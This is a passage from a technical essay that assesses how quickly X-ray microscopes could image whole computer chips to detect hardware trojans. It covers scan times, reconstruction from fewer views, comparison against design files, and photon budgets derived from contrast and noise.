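The fastest recent scan of a chip used a lens-based X-ray microscope instead of ptychography. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (Nikitin, Mittone and colleagues, 2025) describes the scan, done at the upgraded Advanced Photon Source, now a fourth-generation synchrotron. In the microscope, a zone plate acts as a lens, projecting a magnified image of the chip onto a camera. It can resolve features of about 50 nanometres, which is coarser than the best ptychography, but the camera records the whole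 field in one exposure instead of hundreds of overlapping spots.

They placed a chip 2 millimetres square on a tilted rotating stage and took 1,200 views of a patch 20 by 20 micrometres. At 0.05 seconds per view, the scan took about a minute. For a circuit 5 micrometres deep, that is more than 250,000 elements per second, roughly 50 times as fast as the Swiss fine scan.

One square centimetre contains 250,000 patches of this size, which would take about 174 days to expose at a minute each. The small reference die, a simple chip on an old node, contains 10,000. A resolution of 50 nanometres is fine enough for it, so an existing microscope, at its measured speed, could scan the whole die with about seven days of exposure.

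But nobody has done this yet, and exposure is only part of the work. Nikitin's team aligned the sample by hand, which took much longer than the scan itself, and 10,000 patches would require automatic alignment. Heat and radiation also damaged some samples during alignment. The team plans to image flat samples of millimetre size by stitching neighbouring patches together. The large die has wires at a 32 nanometre pitch, and a resolution of 50 nanometres is about three times too coarse for them.

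A synchrotron may not be necessary for old nodes, but without one the scan is much slower. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes an instrument built into an electron microscope at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The electron beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip, creating a tiny source of X-rays. The X-rays spread out as they pass through the circuit and cast a shadow, magnified about 25,000 times, on a detector 256 millimetres away.

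Fonseca and colleagues scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip from a 130 nanometre node in just over 10 hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. The same region had taken about 240 hours with their earlier detector. At the new speed, the small reference die would take about 19 years. They judge that a scan of less than two hours would have given a comparable image, which would cut the time for the die to under four years. The method also damages the chip. They ground it down to six circuit layers and thinned the silicon to 8.6 micrometres.

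Recent work in ptychography has concentrated on resolution. In *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography* (2026), Dong, Zhou and colleagues used the High Energy Photon Source in China, another fourth-generation ring. They focused the beam with curved mirrors, a more advanced version of the Kirkpatrick–Baez mirrors in the Swiss projection, and resolved details finer than 8 nanometres. This is good evidence that such mirrors can achieve high resolution, which had been in doubt because they produce weaker signals at the wide angles that carry fine detail.

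However, the sample was a flat test pattern, not a chip, and speed was not the aim. Each point took one second of exposure and 0.99 seconds of dead time. At that pace, the 1.4 million patterns of the Swiss fine scan would take about a month. Half of that would be dead time, which a higher flux would not shorten.

The Swiss Light Source is now also a fourth-generation ring. Holler (2026), in *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS*, reports that the beamline has entirely new optics for coherent imaging and a fast shutter to handle the expected X-ray power. The chip result he cites is still the 4-nanometre scan, which the team made before the upgrade.

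The table below compares the three-dimensional scans, scaled to one square centimetre. The scaling is by area, except for the 2024 and 2026 scans, which are scaled by volume to a depth of 5 micrometres.

| Scan | Region | Resolution | Time | Same pace for 1 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss pillar, 2017 | 10 µm across | 14.6 nm | 24 hours | 3,500 years |
| Swiss coarse scan, 2019 | 300 × 300 µm | 500 nm | 30 hours | 4 years |
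| Swiss fine scan, 2019 | 40 µm across, 4 µm deep | 18.9 nm | 48 to 60 hours | 440 to 540 years |
| Argonne strip, 2022 | 25 × 93 µm, 3.9 µm deep | not stated (14 nm voxels) | 12.5 hours | 61 years |
| Swiss burst scan, 2024 | under 5 µm across | 4 nm | 40 hours | 17,700 years |
| Nikitin and colleagues, 2025 | 20 × 20 µm | about 50 nm | 1 minute | 174 days |
| Fonseca and colleagues, 2026 | 1,200 µm³ | 75 to 80 nm | 10 hours | 475 years |

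### How much the specialists concede

The builders of these microscopes accept much of the argument. Levi and Aeppli called it impractical to scan their stage's full range at the finest setting. That range is 1.44 square centimetres, and at their figure of 60 hours per circle, the scan would take almost 800 years. In 2025, after burst ptychography was introduced, Aidukas and colleagues wrote that such methods lack the throughput for large-scale inspection, so they did not think the new method had solved the problem.

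Dick James of TechInsights raised a different difficulty in 2017: "The industry is getting ahead of this technique already." Chip features keep shrinking while the microscopes improve. Each time the wires halve in size, a microscope has to become eight times faster to keep its scan time the same. Old nodes don't have this problem, because their dimensions are fixed.

Optimists can reply that nobody designed these scans to cover a large area. Holler and colleagues wrote that the area of the 2014 image was "only limited by measurement time used", and Nikitin's team states that it did not try to optimise speed or resolution. Extrapolating from a demonstration includes all its inefficiencies, such as a stage that stops at each spot or a person who aligns each sample. The Argonne strip scan supports this reply. It covered area eight times faster than the Swiss scan, though possibly at a coarser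 resolution, and it predated the ring's upgrade.

Levi made a stronger claim after the 4-nanometre result. He said in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits with a record 4nm* (2024) that with a few upgrades, including more X-ray flux, there was "no real barrier" to offering three-dimensional imaging of chips as a service, at resolutions below one nanometre. He did not say how large an area could be imaged or how long it would take. The claim is plausible for small regions of a chip but not for a whole die. The large reference die would contain 64 times as many elements at 1 nanometre as at 4, so scanning it would take more than a century even at 10,000 times the speed of the burst scan.

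New instruments will test the reply more directly. *The PtychoProbe Beamline* describes a microscope at the upgraded Advanced Photon Source that its designers intended for flat maps of 10 by 10 millimetres, the area of the large reference die, and for three-dimensional samples up to 3 millimetres across. They expected to open it to users in mid-2026. Its stage moves at millimetres per second with a precision better than 2.5 nanometres. These are design figures, and they do not include how long a three-dimensional scan of that size would take.

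The reply is much stronger for coarse scans than for fine ones. At a minute per patch, removing overhead and automating alignment could plausibly bring the scan of a small die down to a week or two, without any new physics. At 4 nanometres, scanning the large die within a month would require a speed-up of more than 200,000 times. Better engineering of the existing scan could provide only a small part of that. The rest would have to come from more light and faster detectors, or from measuring much less of the chip.

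## The view that only part of the information needs to be measured

A full scan uses no prior knowledge of the chip, although the inspector usually has a lot. The wires lie in flat layers, and most of them run in one of two perpendicular directions. The designer also has a file that gives the position of every shape on every layer. Holler and colleagues suggested in 2020 that reconstruction software could use this knowledge to work from fewer views. Researchers have since tested several ways of measuring less, which cut the time spent on fine views or on the whole scan by a factor of 3 to 16. But an inspector looking for a hardware trojan needs to see where the chip differs from what is expected, and some of these methods preserve those differences much better than others.

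### A coarse overview and a few fine scans

The simplest way to save time is to scan most of the chip coarsely and only a few regions finely. LamNI can do both without changing the setup. In the 2019 scans of the 16 nanometre chip, the coarse overview covered about 72 times the area of the fine scan. Scanning the whole overview area at the fine setting would have taken about six months, but the two scans together took 90 hours, almost 50 times less.

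All of this saving comes from not finely scanning 98.6% of the area. An overview at 500 nanometres shows little more than the thick upper wiring, so it can help the inspector choose a region but cannot verify the rest of the chip. At the measured speed, a fine scan of even 1% of the large reference die would take almost five years. If scanning became 10,000 times faster, it would take about four hours.

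An inspector who has the design could make sensible use of scarce beam time by picking out the circuits that matter most in a verification chip, such as those that store secret keys or sign the evidence. However, a trojan can sit outside the circuit it attacks, because it can tap one of the circuit's wires anywhere along the wire's length.

### Fine views at only some angles

Another approach covers the whole sample but takes fine views only from the most informative angles. A long, straight wire scatters X-rays strongly at right angles to its length and weakly in other directions. The wires in a chip run in two perpendicular directions, so the diffraction patterns contain most of the fine detail when the sample is near one of two rotation angles. Fine views from other angles add radiation dose but little detail.

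*Data-driven ptychographic X-ray tomography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this idea on a chip. The researchers made a three-dimensional image at 30 nanometres, took fine views with 3-nanometre pixels at fewer than 30% of the angles, and combined the two. For comparison, they also took fine views at the remaining angles. To their surprise, the image from fewer views was better. They attributed this to radiation damage, because the extra views deform the chip while the reconstruction assumes that it stays the same.

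Leaving out 70% of the fine views therefore made the result no worse in this test, although the results were preliminary and the team gave no scan times. In 2025 Aidukas and colleagues proposed going further by adjusting the settings of each view to its angle, but they also gave no figure for the time saved. If such methods made laminography three times faster, the 470 years needed to scan the large reference die at 19 nanometres would fall to about 150.

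Measuring less in this way is fairly safe when looking for trojans. Every part of the sample appears in both the coarse and the fine views, so the software doesn't have to fill in missing parts. A trojan made of ordinary cells and wires would run in the same two directions as everything around it, so the fine views would record it. Only a structure at an unusual angle would appear less sharply.

### Reconstruction from fewer views

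Neural networks that have learned what circuits look like can save more. *Advantage of Machine Learning over Maximum Likelihood in Limited-Angle Low-Photon X-Ray Tomography* (2021) shows this with artificial circuits. A program called CircuitFaker generates random blocks of wiring, for example 16 by 16 by 8 cells. Some layers contain wires running one way, others contain wires running across them, and the layers between contain vias. When a cell contains wire, the program fills the next cell with a set probability, which produces longer wires.

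The researchers simulated X-ray images of these blocks from a limited range of angles and computed a rough reconstruction from them. They then trained a network to turn the rough reconstruction into the true circuit. Such a network learns the wiring rules from its examples and uses them to fill in what the X-ray images don't determine.

*Attentional Ptycho-Tomography*, or APT, describes the same approach on a real chip, the strip scanned at Argonne. The full scan had 349 views, but the team found that 29 were enough for an image of similar quality, with the sample turned only 17° in either direction instead of 70°. Software first computes a crude volume of five slices, which the network then expands to 280 layers. The total time, including computing, fell by a factor of 108. Measuring alone took a twelfth of the time, and at that pace one square centimetre would take about 5 years instead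 of 61.

The narrow range of angles suits a flat die. At 17° the X-rays cross only 5% more material than they do face-on, while at 70° they cross three times as much. But views from nearly the same direction contain little information about depth. If a wire moves up by 100 nanometres, its image shifts by 94 nanometres in a view at 70° but only 29 nanometres in a view at 17°. The network has to fill in much of the missing depth information from what it has learned.

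The network learned from other parts of the same chip, with the 349-view reconstruction as the correct answer. For each chip design, an inspector would therefore need a full scan of part of a chip before the savings began. The team warns that the network would need retraining for significantly different structures, such as wires at 45°. They also had no design file, so they could compare the result only with their own full scan. Some layers were ambiguous even in that scan, and the team left them out of the error scores.

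*Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* presents a method, ADePt, that needs no training examples. Its network starts from random noise and produces a trial volume. Software calculates the views this volume would give and adjusts the network over 1,500 rounds until they match the measured views. A penalty on variation within the volume favours uniform blocks with sharp edges, which is roughly what wires look like.

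With ADePt, the team cut the number of views from 2,000 to 125 and the measuring time for a region of 26 by 38 micrometres from 11.1 hours to 42 minutes. At that rate, one square centimetre would take 8 years instead of 127. Some fine features were clearer than in the full scan, but "at the cost of quantitativeness", meaning that the brightness of a spot is no longer a reliable measure of the material there. The team again left ambiguous layers out of the scores.

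Newer methods build in stronger assumptions about the object. Xie and Blaschko (2026), in *NAB*, developed a network designed for rectangular shapes, to inspect industrial objects from few views. *Advanced Brain Tissue Imaging with Data-Consistent Diffusion Priors in Laminographic X-Ray Nanoimaging* (2026) addresses the missing cone of laminography with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and adds physical constraints to keep the result consistent with the measurements. *LaminoDiff* (2026) also applies a generative model to laminography. Chips are far more regular than brain tissue, so a model trained on them could probably fill in more of the picture from fewer views, but it would also be more likely to replace an unusual feature with a normal one.

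### Comparing the chip with its design

An inspector who has the design file needs to know only whether the chip matches it. Holler's group put fake wiring into the design file and detected it. They also checked that the connections in part of the lowest metal layer agreed with the design. But they didn't report how often the software would miss a change or raise a false alarm.

The best measured rates come from electron microscopes. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) compared four chips with their design files. A red team altered ten places in each file to imitate a factory that had secretly changed the chip. In four of those places, the file now showed only filler where the chip had a logic cell, and in the other six it showed a different logic cell from the chip's. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

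The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the layer that contains the cells. Their software looked for vias where there should have been only filler. To find swapped cells, it compared each cell with a reference cell of the same type.

| Node | Area | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
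| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The software missed 3 of the 40 changes, or 7.5%. All three were replaced cells on the 28 nanometre chip, where it missed half of the six replacements. With so few trials, the true miss rate for such replacements could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The false alarms were few enough for a person to check by eye.

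This is also quick on old nodes. At the speed achieved on the 90 nanometre chip, imaging the small reference die would take less than three days. But the method destroys the chip, and the images show only the lowest layer, so they would not show a change in the wiring above it.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images. They found all 40 changes by locating the vias in each cell and averaging their positions over 50 examples of every cell type. However, all four cell libraries (the sets of ready-made cells from which designers build a chip) contained pairs of cells that look almost or exactly alike but do different things. Most of these pairs were logical opposites. Better images alone would not solve the problem, because the layouts are so similar. On paper, the team designed a backdoor for a small processor by swapping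 just a few such cells.

A designer can remedy this early on by excluding the indistinguishable cells. When Dorschel's group did this in a 28 nanometre design, the area grew by only 0.013%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. States that commission a verification chip could require this exclusion from the start, but they couldn't for a chip already on the market.

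### Faster instruments that give up resolution

Comparing the image with a known design also makes coarser instruments more useful, because the image only has to be good enough to distinguish the expected structure from an altered one. The fastest example is the lens-based microscope at the Advanced Photon Source, which images a field of 20 by 20 micrometres in one minute at a resolution of about 50 nanometres. Nikitin and colleagues tilted its rotation stage by 20° as a compromise, because a larger tilt would widen the missing cone and a smaller one would send the beam through too much silicon.

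The camera has enough pixels to cover a field of roughly 43 by 32 micrometres. However, a wider beam spreads the same photons over more of the chip, so a larger field needs longer exposures and mainly saves overhead time. Taking fewer views would help more. With 125 views, as in ADePt, instead of 1,200, the small reference die would need about 17 hours of exposure instead of seven days. That combination is untested, but Nikitin's team proposes limiting scans to a subset of angles, mainly to reduce damage.

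The team also expects better resolution. It has a second lens with finer rings, but needs more stable conditions in the experimental station to use it. It aims to do tomography of one small field at 10 nanometres within a few seconds.

Laboratory instruments are much slower than synchrotrons, but Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2023), in *Nanoscale X-ray Tomography of Integrated Circuits using a Hybrid Electron/X-ray Microscope*, point out that synchrotrons are hard to get access to and could not be placed inside a chip factory or a security agency. Their instrument is the one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that now has a 4-megapixel detector. Fonseca and colleagues used it to scan about 25 by 10 micrometres in 10 hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. The old detector had needed at least 210 hours.

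The new detector is wide enough to catch rays across a 33.5° range at every position of the sample. Seven rotation angles were therefore enough to cover a 78.5° arc, with detail in depth expected to be only 1.6 times coarser than across the chip. The reconstruction used no neural network to fill in missing views and no prior knowledge of the circuit.

The scan also collected far more data than a simple check would require. By a common rule, people can reliably see a feature when its contrast is five times the noise. The wire that Fonseca's team measured had a contrast 69 times the noise, which fits their estimate that less than two hours would have been enough. This suggests that any inspection could easily save time by stopping once the image is good enough to answer the question.

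### How a trojan could slip through

None of the groups working with fewer views planted a change in a chip to see whether the reconstruction would show it. There is good reason to worry that it might not. When the data are sparse, software has to weigh what it measures against what it expects:

odds of a change after the scan = odds before the scan × strength of the evidence.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a gap occurs in only one of every 1,000 places where a wire normally continues, and that the few X-ray views taken of one such place are 20 times as likely if there is a gap as if there isn't. The odds of a gap are then about 1 to 50, so the software draws an unbroken wire. On ordinary chips, this would be right 50 times out of 51. But if someone has cut the wire on purpose, the drawing hides the cut. With a full scan, the ratio might be a million to one instead of 20 to one, which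 would easily outweigh the rarity of gaps. A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training it to make as few errors as possible on ordinary circuits tends to lead it to the same answer.

The published error scores can't rule this out. They measure the share of the whole test region's volume that the software gets wrong. Puschner's red team changed one cell in about 85,000, so a reconstruction could miss every such change and still score almost perfectly.

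ADePt is somewhat safer than APT in this respect. Its software keeps comparing the trial volume with the measured views, so the final image can't strongly contradict them. In APT, the trained network produces the final image, and nothing checks that image against the diffraction patterns. But many circuits fit 125 views about equally well, and ADePt still has to select one of them.

The design file is even riskier as a source of expectations. Holler's group proposed using it both to reduce the number of views and to check the finished image. Either use is reasonable on its own, but doing both is circular, because an image whose gaps were filled from the design will tend to match the design whether or not the chip does.

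An attacker can also exploit a predictable scan plan. If inspectors always look closely at the circuits that store keys, the attacker can put the trojan somewhere else. If they always scan from the same narrow range of angles, the attacker can make a change that barely shows from those angles, such as moving a connection from one layer to another directly above it.

An attacker can change what a transistor does by altering its doping, the trace elements that make silicon conduct, without changing the wiring or any other visible shape. Even a complete scan of the wiring would miss this. Holler and colleagues note that the same microscope can detect such trace elements by X-ray fluorescence, the characteristic X-rays that atoms emit when the beam strikes them, but they gave no estimate of how long this would take over a whole die.

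### What an inspector could do about it

The simplest answer to a predictable plan is to choose the regions at random after the factory has finished the chip. If inspectors scan a fraction f of the die finely and the trojan has altered k places scattered independently across it, the chance of scanning at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a chip is altered in one place, scanning a random 10% of the die gives a 10% chance of finding the alteration. If it is altered in ten places, the same scan has a 65% chance of finding at least one, and scanning about a quarter of the die raises that to 95%. A compact trojan counts as one place, so scanning random regions offers weak protection on a single chip. The odds improve if many chips carry the same alteration and inspectors scan different regions of each. Random viewing angles would also make it harder to hide a change in a blind direction.

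A stronger check is to compare the raw measurements with the design before any network has filled the gaps. Software can use the design file to calculate the views or diffraction patterns that a correct chip should produce, then look for places where the measurements differ from them by more than the noise. This covers the whole area and needs fewer angles than a full three-dimensional image. At the average speed of the Swiss flat image published in 2014, one view of the small reference die at about 41 nanometres would take about 33 hours, so five views would take about a week.

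Real chips never match their design files exactly. Holler's group observes that manufactured wiring "can deviate considerably from the intended design" even when all the connections are right. If the inspector sets the tolerance too tightly, the software will flag harmless differences all over the chip, but if it is too loose, the software will miss a small trojan. Puschner's method suggests comparing copies of the same cell with each other instead of with the design file, since a chip contains thousands of copies of the same few hundred cells. That works against a change to a few copies but not against a change to all of them. Neither group measured how often a comparison of raw X-ray data would miss a trojan.

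Where the data and the design disagree, the inspector can image the spot again, because the chip still exists after X-ray imaging. This is an advantage over electron microscopes. Suppose software flagged 360 spots on a die, the number of false alarms on Puschner's 28 nanometre chip. At the Swiss fine-scan speed of 5,000 resolution elements per second, imaging a block 2 by 2 micrometres wide and 5 micrometres deep at 19 nanometre resolution would take about 10 minutes. All 360 would take 60 hours, plus the time to move to and align each one.

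Software could also flag the places where its reconstruction is uncertain. *Integrating Generative and Physics-Based Models for Ptychographic Imaging with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) pursues this for ptychography. But an uncertainty estimate that relies on what circuits normally look like can be wrong in the same places as the image. A second look at the flagged places removes false alarms but can't catch a trojan that the first scan never flagged, so the miss rate depends on how much the first scan measured and how much its reconstruction relied on assumptions.

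## How many photons a full die needs

Taking fewer views saves detector frames and stage movement, but the microscope still has to send enough X-ray photons through every part of the die to distinguish copper from silicon. The number needed depends on the contrast between the two materials and the random noise in photon counts. For a whole die, the total sets a minimum scan time that a faster detector or stage cannot shorten.

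### Contrast and noise

A resolution element may contain copper or only silicon, the background. The microscope sends n photons through it. If the element's brightness in the image is F with copper and B with only silicon, the expected photon counts are n × F and n × B, and the signal is the difference between them.

Photons arrive at random, so repeated counts vary by about the square root of their average. A count that averages 10,000 typically varies by 100, or 1%. The noise in the difference combines the variation of both counts, which makes it the square root of n × (F + B). Du and Jacobsen (2020), in *Relative merits and limiting factors for x-ray and electron microscopy*, divide the signal by this noise and solve for n:

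photons per element = (signal-to-noise ratio)² × (F + B) ÷ (F − B)².

Because the difference in brightness is squared, a wire with half the contrast needs about four times as many photons.

Deng and colleagues print this fraction upside down, both in their accepted manuscript and in the journal. As printed, it means that a wire that looked exactly like its background would need no photons. The number they calculate agrees with the correct formula, so the error is only in the printed one.

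The usual target for the signal-to-noise ratio, known as the Rose criterion, is 5, which gives the factor of 25 in most published estimates. This target is based on what people can see, and may be too low for software that has to judge every element of a die. At a ratio of 5, a program that judged each element alone, by whether its brightness was closer to that of copper or silicon, would be wrong about once in 5,000 elements. The large reference die has 63 trillion elements at 20 nanometres, so more than 12 billion would be wrong. A program can do much better by also looking at neighbouring elements, since a wire is usually many elements long. Doubling the ratio to 10 would take four times as many photons and, if photon statistics were the only source of noise, would leave only about 50 wrong elements on the whole die.

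### Phase contrast and the choice of energy

Copper absorbs some X-rays and shifts the phase of the rest. The phase shift is much easier to detect. In standard tables of refractive indices, the difference between copper and silicon at 10 kiloelectronvolts is about six times as large for phase shift as for absorption. An image based on absorption alone would therefore need nearly 40 times as many photons.

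Even the phase shift is small. A cube of copper 20 nanometres wide shifts the wave by about 0.2% of a wavelength compared with the same thickness of silicon. Du and Jacobsen calculate the brightness for Zernike phase contrast, a method that uses a ring-shaped plate to turn phase shifts into differences in brightness. Ptychography has no such plate, but Du and colleagues consider the result a good approximation for it too. With this method the copper cube is about 2.25% brighter than its surroundings, so F is 1.0225 if B is 1:

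25 × 2.0225 ÷ 0.0225² ≈ 100,000 photons.

The upside-down version would give less than a hundredth of a photon.

Thick silicon under the circuit also absorbs part of the beam. If only a tenth of the photons get through, the microscope has to send ten times as many. More energetic X-rays penetrate better, but copper shifts their phase less. Where absorption is negligible, doubling the photon energy quadruples the number of photons required. Doubling the energy also cuts the coherent flux to a quarter, so the exposure takes 16 times as long.

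Du's group found that a good compromise is the photon energy at which the attenuation length, the distance over which the beam falls to 37% of its strength, equals the specimen's thickness. In silicon this length is about 130 micrometres at 10 kiloelectronvolts and about 30 micrometres at 6. Deng and colleagues recommend 6 to 15 kiloelectronvolts for chips in general and 10 to 15 for silicon at least 200 micrometres thick. At 10 kiloelectronvolts, a photon travels on average about 6 millimetres through silicon before it scatters without losing energy and about 40 millimetres before it scatters and loses some. Few photons therefore scatter twice inside a chip, and thick silicon dims the image without blurring it much.

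### A prediction and two experiments

Deng's group calculated that seeing 20-nanometre copper through 240 micrometres of silicon and another 2 micrometres of copper takes 840,000 photons per resolution element at 10 kiloelectronvolts. A rough check gives nearly the same number, since about 11% of the beam gets through that much material, and 100,000 divided by 0.11 is about 900,000. The simplified formulas in their paper square the absorption factor, which would raise the answer to nearly 8 million. The check shows that this is a second misprint, and Du and Jacobsen's formula does not square the factor.

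In the experiment, about 2,600 photons fell on each square nanometre of the chip, or about a million on each 20-nanometre square. That was a quarter more than predicted, and the team resolved details finer than 20 nanometres.

The team expected a resolution of 18 nanometres from this exposure, but they assumed that a smaller element needs as many photons as a larger one. Allowing for the smaller element's weaker contrast gives 19 nanometres. Du and colleagues later cited the experiment as an exact match, with 840,000 photons per 20-nanometre square, but that many photons fell on a square 18 nanometres wide. These discrepancies are small, and the agreement is still good.

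The formula also worked for frozen algae, a very different material. It predicted that 20-nanometre resolution would need 4.5 million photons per element at 5 kiloelectronvolts, and an experiment reached 18 nanometres with 3.7 million. Both tests used two-dimensional images at nearly the same resolution, so they support the formula's absolute numbers better than they support its use at 4 nanometres.

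### Sharing the photons among the views

The individual views in a three-dimensional scan don't each have to show every wire clearly, because the reconstruction pools the photons from all the views, a principle called dose fractionation. If they did, a scan with 2,000 views would need 2,000 times as many photons as a flat image. Howells, Beetz and colleagues explain in *An assessment of the resolution limitation due to radiation-damage* that Hegerl and Hoppe proved a three-dimensional image needs only the same total exposure as one flat image with the same resolution and statistical certainty.

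Suppose a scan divides 840,000 photons per element equally among 2,000 views. Each view gets 420 photons per element and has a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 0.11, too low for anyone to see the wire. Adding up all the views makes the signal 2,000 times as large but the noise only about 45 times as large, because random errors partly cancel. The ratio in the finished image is therefore 5, the same as in a single flat image made with all the photons.

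The depth of the circuit doesn't increase the number of photons needed either, except through absorption. At 20 nanometres, the large reference die's circuit is 250 elements deep, but each photon passes through the whole depth and so contributes information about every element along its path.

Dose fractionation was controversial at first because it implies that pictures that look useless on their own can combine into a good one. *Dose fractionation theorem in 3-D reconstruction (tomography)* describes a simulated test on a realistic model made from an electron micrograph. According to Howells and colleagues, simulations by McEwen, Downing and Glaeser showed that the principle also holds with strong absorption, uneven contrast and a missing range of angles. The missing angles matter for chips because laminography always leaves out some directions. The original proofs assumed weak contrast,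 but *The Limits of Resolution and Dose for Aberration-Corrected Electron Tomography* (2020) shows that this assumption is unnecessary.

The scan still needs enough views for the desired resolution, and the software has to align them correctly. Alignment gets harder as the views get fainter, so in practice a scan can't divide its photons among an unlimited number of views. Du and colleagues point out that biologists already align thousands of very noisy electron microscope images of single particles. Chip wiring, with its many sharp edges, should be no harder to align.

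### Why half the resolution length takes 16 times the photons

Since depth drops out, the total for a flat die is the number of photons per element times the number of squares that cover its surface:

total photons = photons per element × area ÷ resolution².

Halving the resolution length makes the copper in each element half as thick, so it shifts the phase half as much and needs four times the photons. There are also four times as many squares, so the total number of photons rises 16 times. In general, the total grows as the inverse fourth power of the resolution length. The number of resolution elements grows only as the inverse third power, so counting elements alone underestimates how many more photons a finer scan needs.

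Howells and colleagues derive the same law in a different way. They calculate what fraction of the beam a small cube scatters into the detector, and then how many photons the beam must contain for enough to be scattered. They also tested the law by recording two-dimensional diffraction patterns of freeze-dried yeast at increasing exposures. For each exposure, they measured how far from the centre the signal stayed above the detector's noise, which gives the finest detail recorded. The results fitted the fourth-power law well.

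Most of their other data also followed the fourth power, but some followed a lower power, in one case 3.1. For a chip, going from 20 to 4 nanometres would take 625 times as many photons with the fourth power, but only about 150 times as many with a power of 3.1.

A lower power is plausible for a long, straight wire. Software that knows the wire's direction can add up the photons along its length, which doesn't shrink as the wire gets thinner, so the photons needed grow only as the third power. But a via, or a small gap in a wire, is short in every direction, so the fourth power is the safer assumption for an inspector looking for a trojan.

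### The photon budget of a die

At a resolution of 20 nanometres, one square centimetre contains 250 billion squares. At 840,000 photons per square, the large reference die needs 2.1 × 10¹⁷ (210,000 trillion) photons. The fourth-power law gives the totals for other resolutions. The times below exclude overhead and are for beams that deliver 10 billion (10¹⁰) and a trillion (10¹²) usable photons per second.

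| Resolution | Photons for 1 cm² | Time at 10¹⁰ per second | Time at 10¹² per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nm | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 9 hours | 6 minutes |
| 50 nm | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 6 days | 90 minutes |
| 20 nm | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 240 days | 58 hours |
| 10 nm | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 11 years | 39 days |
| 4 nm | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 420 years | 4 years |

The beam in Deng's experiment delivered roughly 400 million photons per second, if the rows of the scan were as far apart as the exposures along each row. Du and colleagues forecast a scan time of about a minute for a millimetre-sized specimen, which would require far more photons per second than even the brighter beam in the table delivers. Delivering 840,000 photons to each pixel in 6 billionths of a second takes about 140 trillion photons per second.

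A beam of a trillion photons per second would deliver enough photons to image a medium-sized die at 20 nanometres in days, but at 4 nanometres it would still take years. No detector or stage could shorten that, so a full scan at 4 nanometres needs a brighter beam, a lower standard of certainty or an image reconstructed partly from assumptions.

Du's group uses pixels half as wide as the resolution and gives each one the full number of photons, which makes their totals four times as high as they would be with pixels as wide as the resolution. The lower figure fits Deng's experiment better, because about a million photons per 20-nanometre square were enough there. The calculation also assumes that the detector catches every photon, so a real scan would take somewhat longer.

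Tilting the die matters more. The 840,000 photons are for a beam that hits the chip face-on. At LamNI's angle of 61°, the path through the chip is twice as long, and the share of photons that gets through 240 micrometres of silicon falls from 11% to about 1%. The tilted die presents half as much area to the beam, which partly offsets this loss, so the scan needs about five times as many photons overall. Thinning the silicon to about 130 micrometres would bring the total back to the figures in the table.

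At 50 nanometres, the small reference die would need 6 hours of exposure at 10 billion photons per second and less than 4 minutes at a trillion. These times are for copper wires, but chips on older nodes often have aluminium ones. Aluminium has almost the same electron density as the silicon dioxide around it, so it shifts the phase of the X-rays only slightly more. By that measure, its contrast is about 13 times weaker than copper's in silicon, so it needs roughly 180 times as many photons. The scan would take about 44 days with the weaker beam and 11 hours with the stronger one. States that commission a verification chip on an old node could save a lot of beam time by choosing a factory that uses copper.

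### What the law does to the published projections

The Swiss group bases its projections for a beam 10,000 times brighter on a scaling law, for which Holler and colleagues cite Howells's work. The projection that a small circle could be imaged at 2 nanometres in 60 hours does follow the fourth power. Going from 19 to 2 nanometres takes about 8,100 times as many photons, which a beam with 10,000 times the flux can deliver in 49 hours.

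The projected times for a square millimetre at 50 nanometres and a square centimetre at 250 nanometres match a calculation that starts from the coarse scan and uses the third power. With the fourth power, the same starting point gives about 330 hours for the square millimetre and 53 hours for the square centimetre.

| Projection | Published time | Third power, coarse scan | Fourth power, coarse scan | Fourth power, fine scan |
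|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm² at 50 nm | under 30 hours | 33 hours | 330 hours | 6 minutes |
| 1 cm² at 250 nm | under 30 hours | 27 hours | 53 hours | 1 minute |

The last column shows that the choice of starting scan matters far more than the choice of power. If photons had limited both scans, their forecasts should be similar, but for the square millimetre they differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The coarse scan, at just over 200 voxels per second, must have been far from its photon limit. Judging by the fine scan, it needed only about half a minute's worth of photons. Holler and colleagues spent nearly all of the 30 hours recording patterns at 0.4 seconds each, and most of that time was probably overhead or more exposure than the resolution required.

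So neither 30 hours nor 330 is a sound forecast for the square millimetre. Imaging a square millimetre of copper wiring at 50 nanometres needs about 90 minutes of exposure at 10 billion photons per second. The projection is plausible on photons alone, but whether it holds for a complete scan depends on how quickly the equipment can record patterns and move the chip.

Even the fine scan may not have reached its photon limit. When the photon supply limits the speed, the number of resolution elements imaged per second should fall in proportion to the resolution length. Going from 18.9 to 4 nanometres should therefore have made the Swiss microscope almost five times slower by this measure. Instead its speed rose from about 3,900 elements per second in 2019 to 14,000 in the burst scan, even though the ring had not yet been upgraded. One sample was a tilted chip and the other a bare pillar, but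 this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Engineers could therefore remove some of the 470 years that the large die would take at the fine scan's speed without more light.

### Radiation damage

More photons also mean a higher dose. The dose to the copper is the number of photons per unit area, times the energy of each photon, times the fraction absorbed per kilogram. Splitting the same photons among many views does not reduce the dose.

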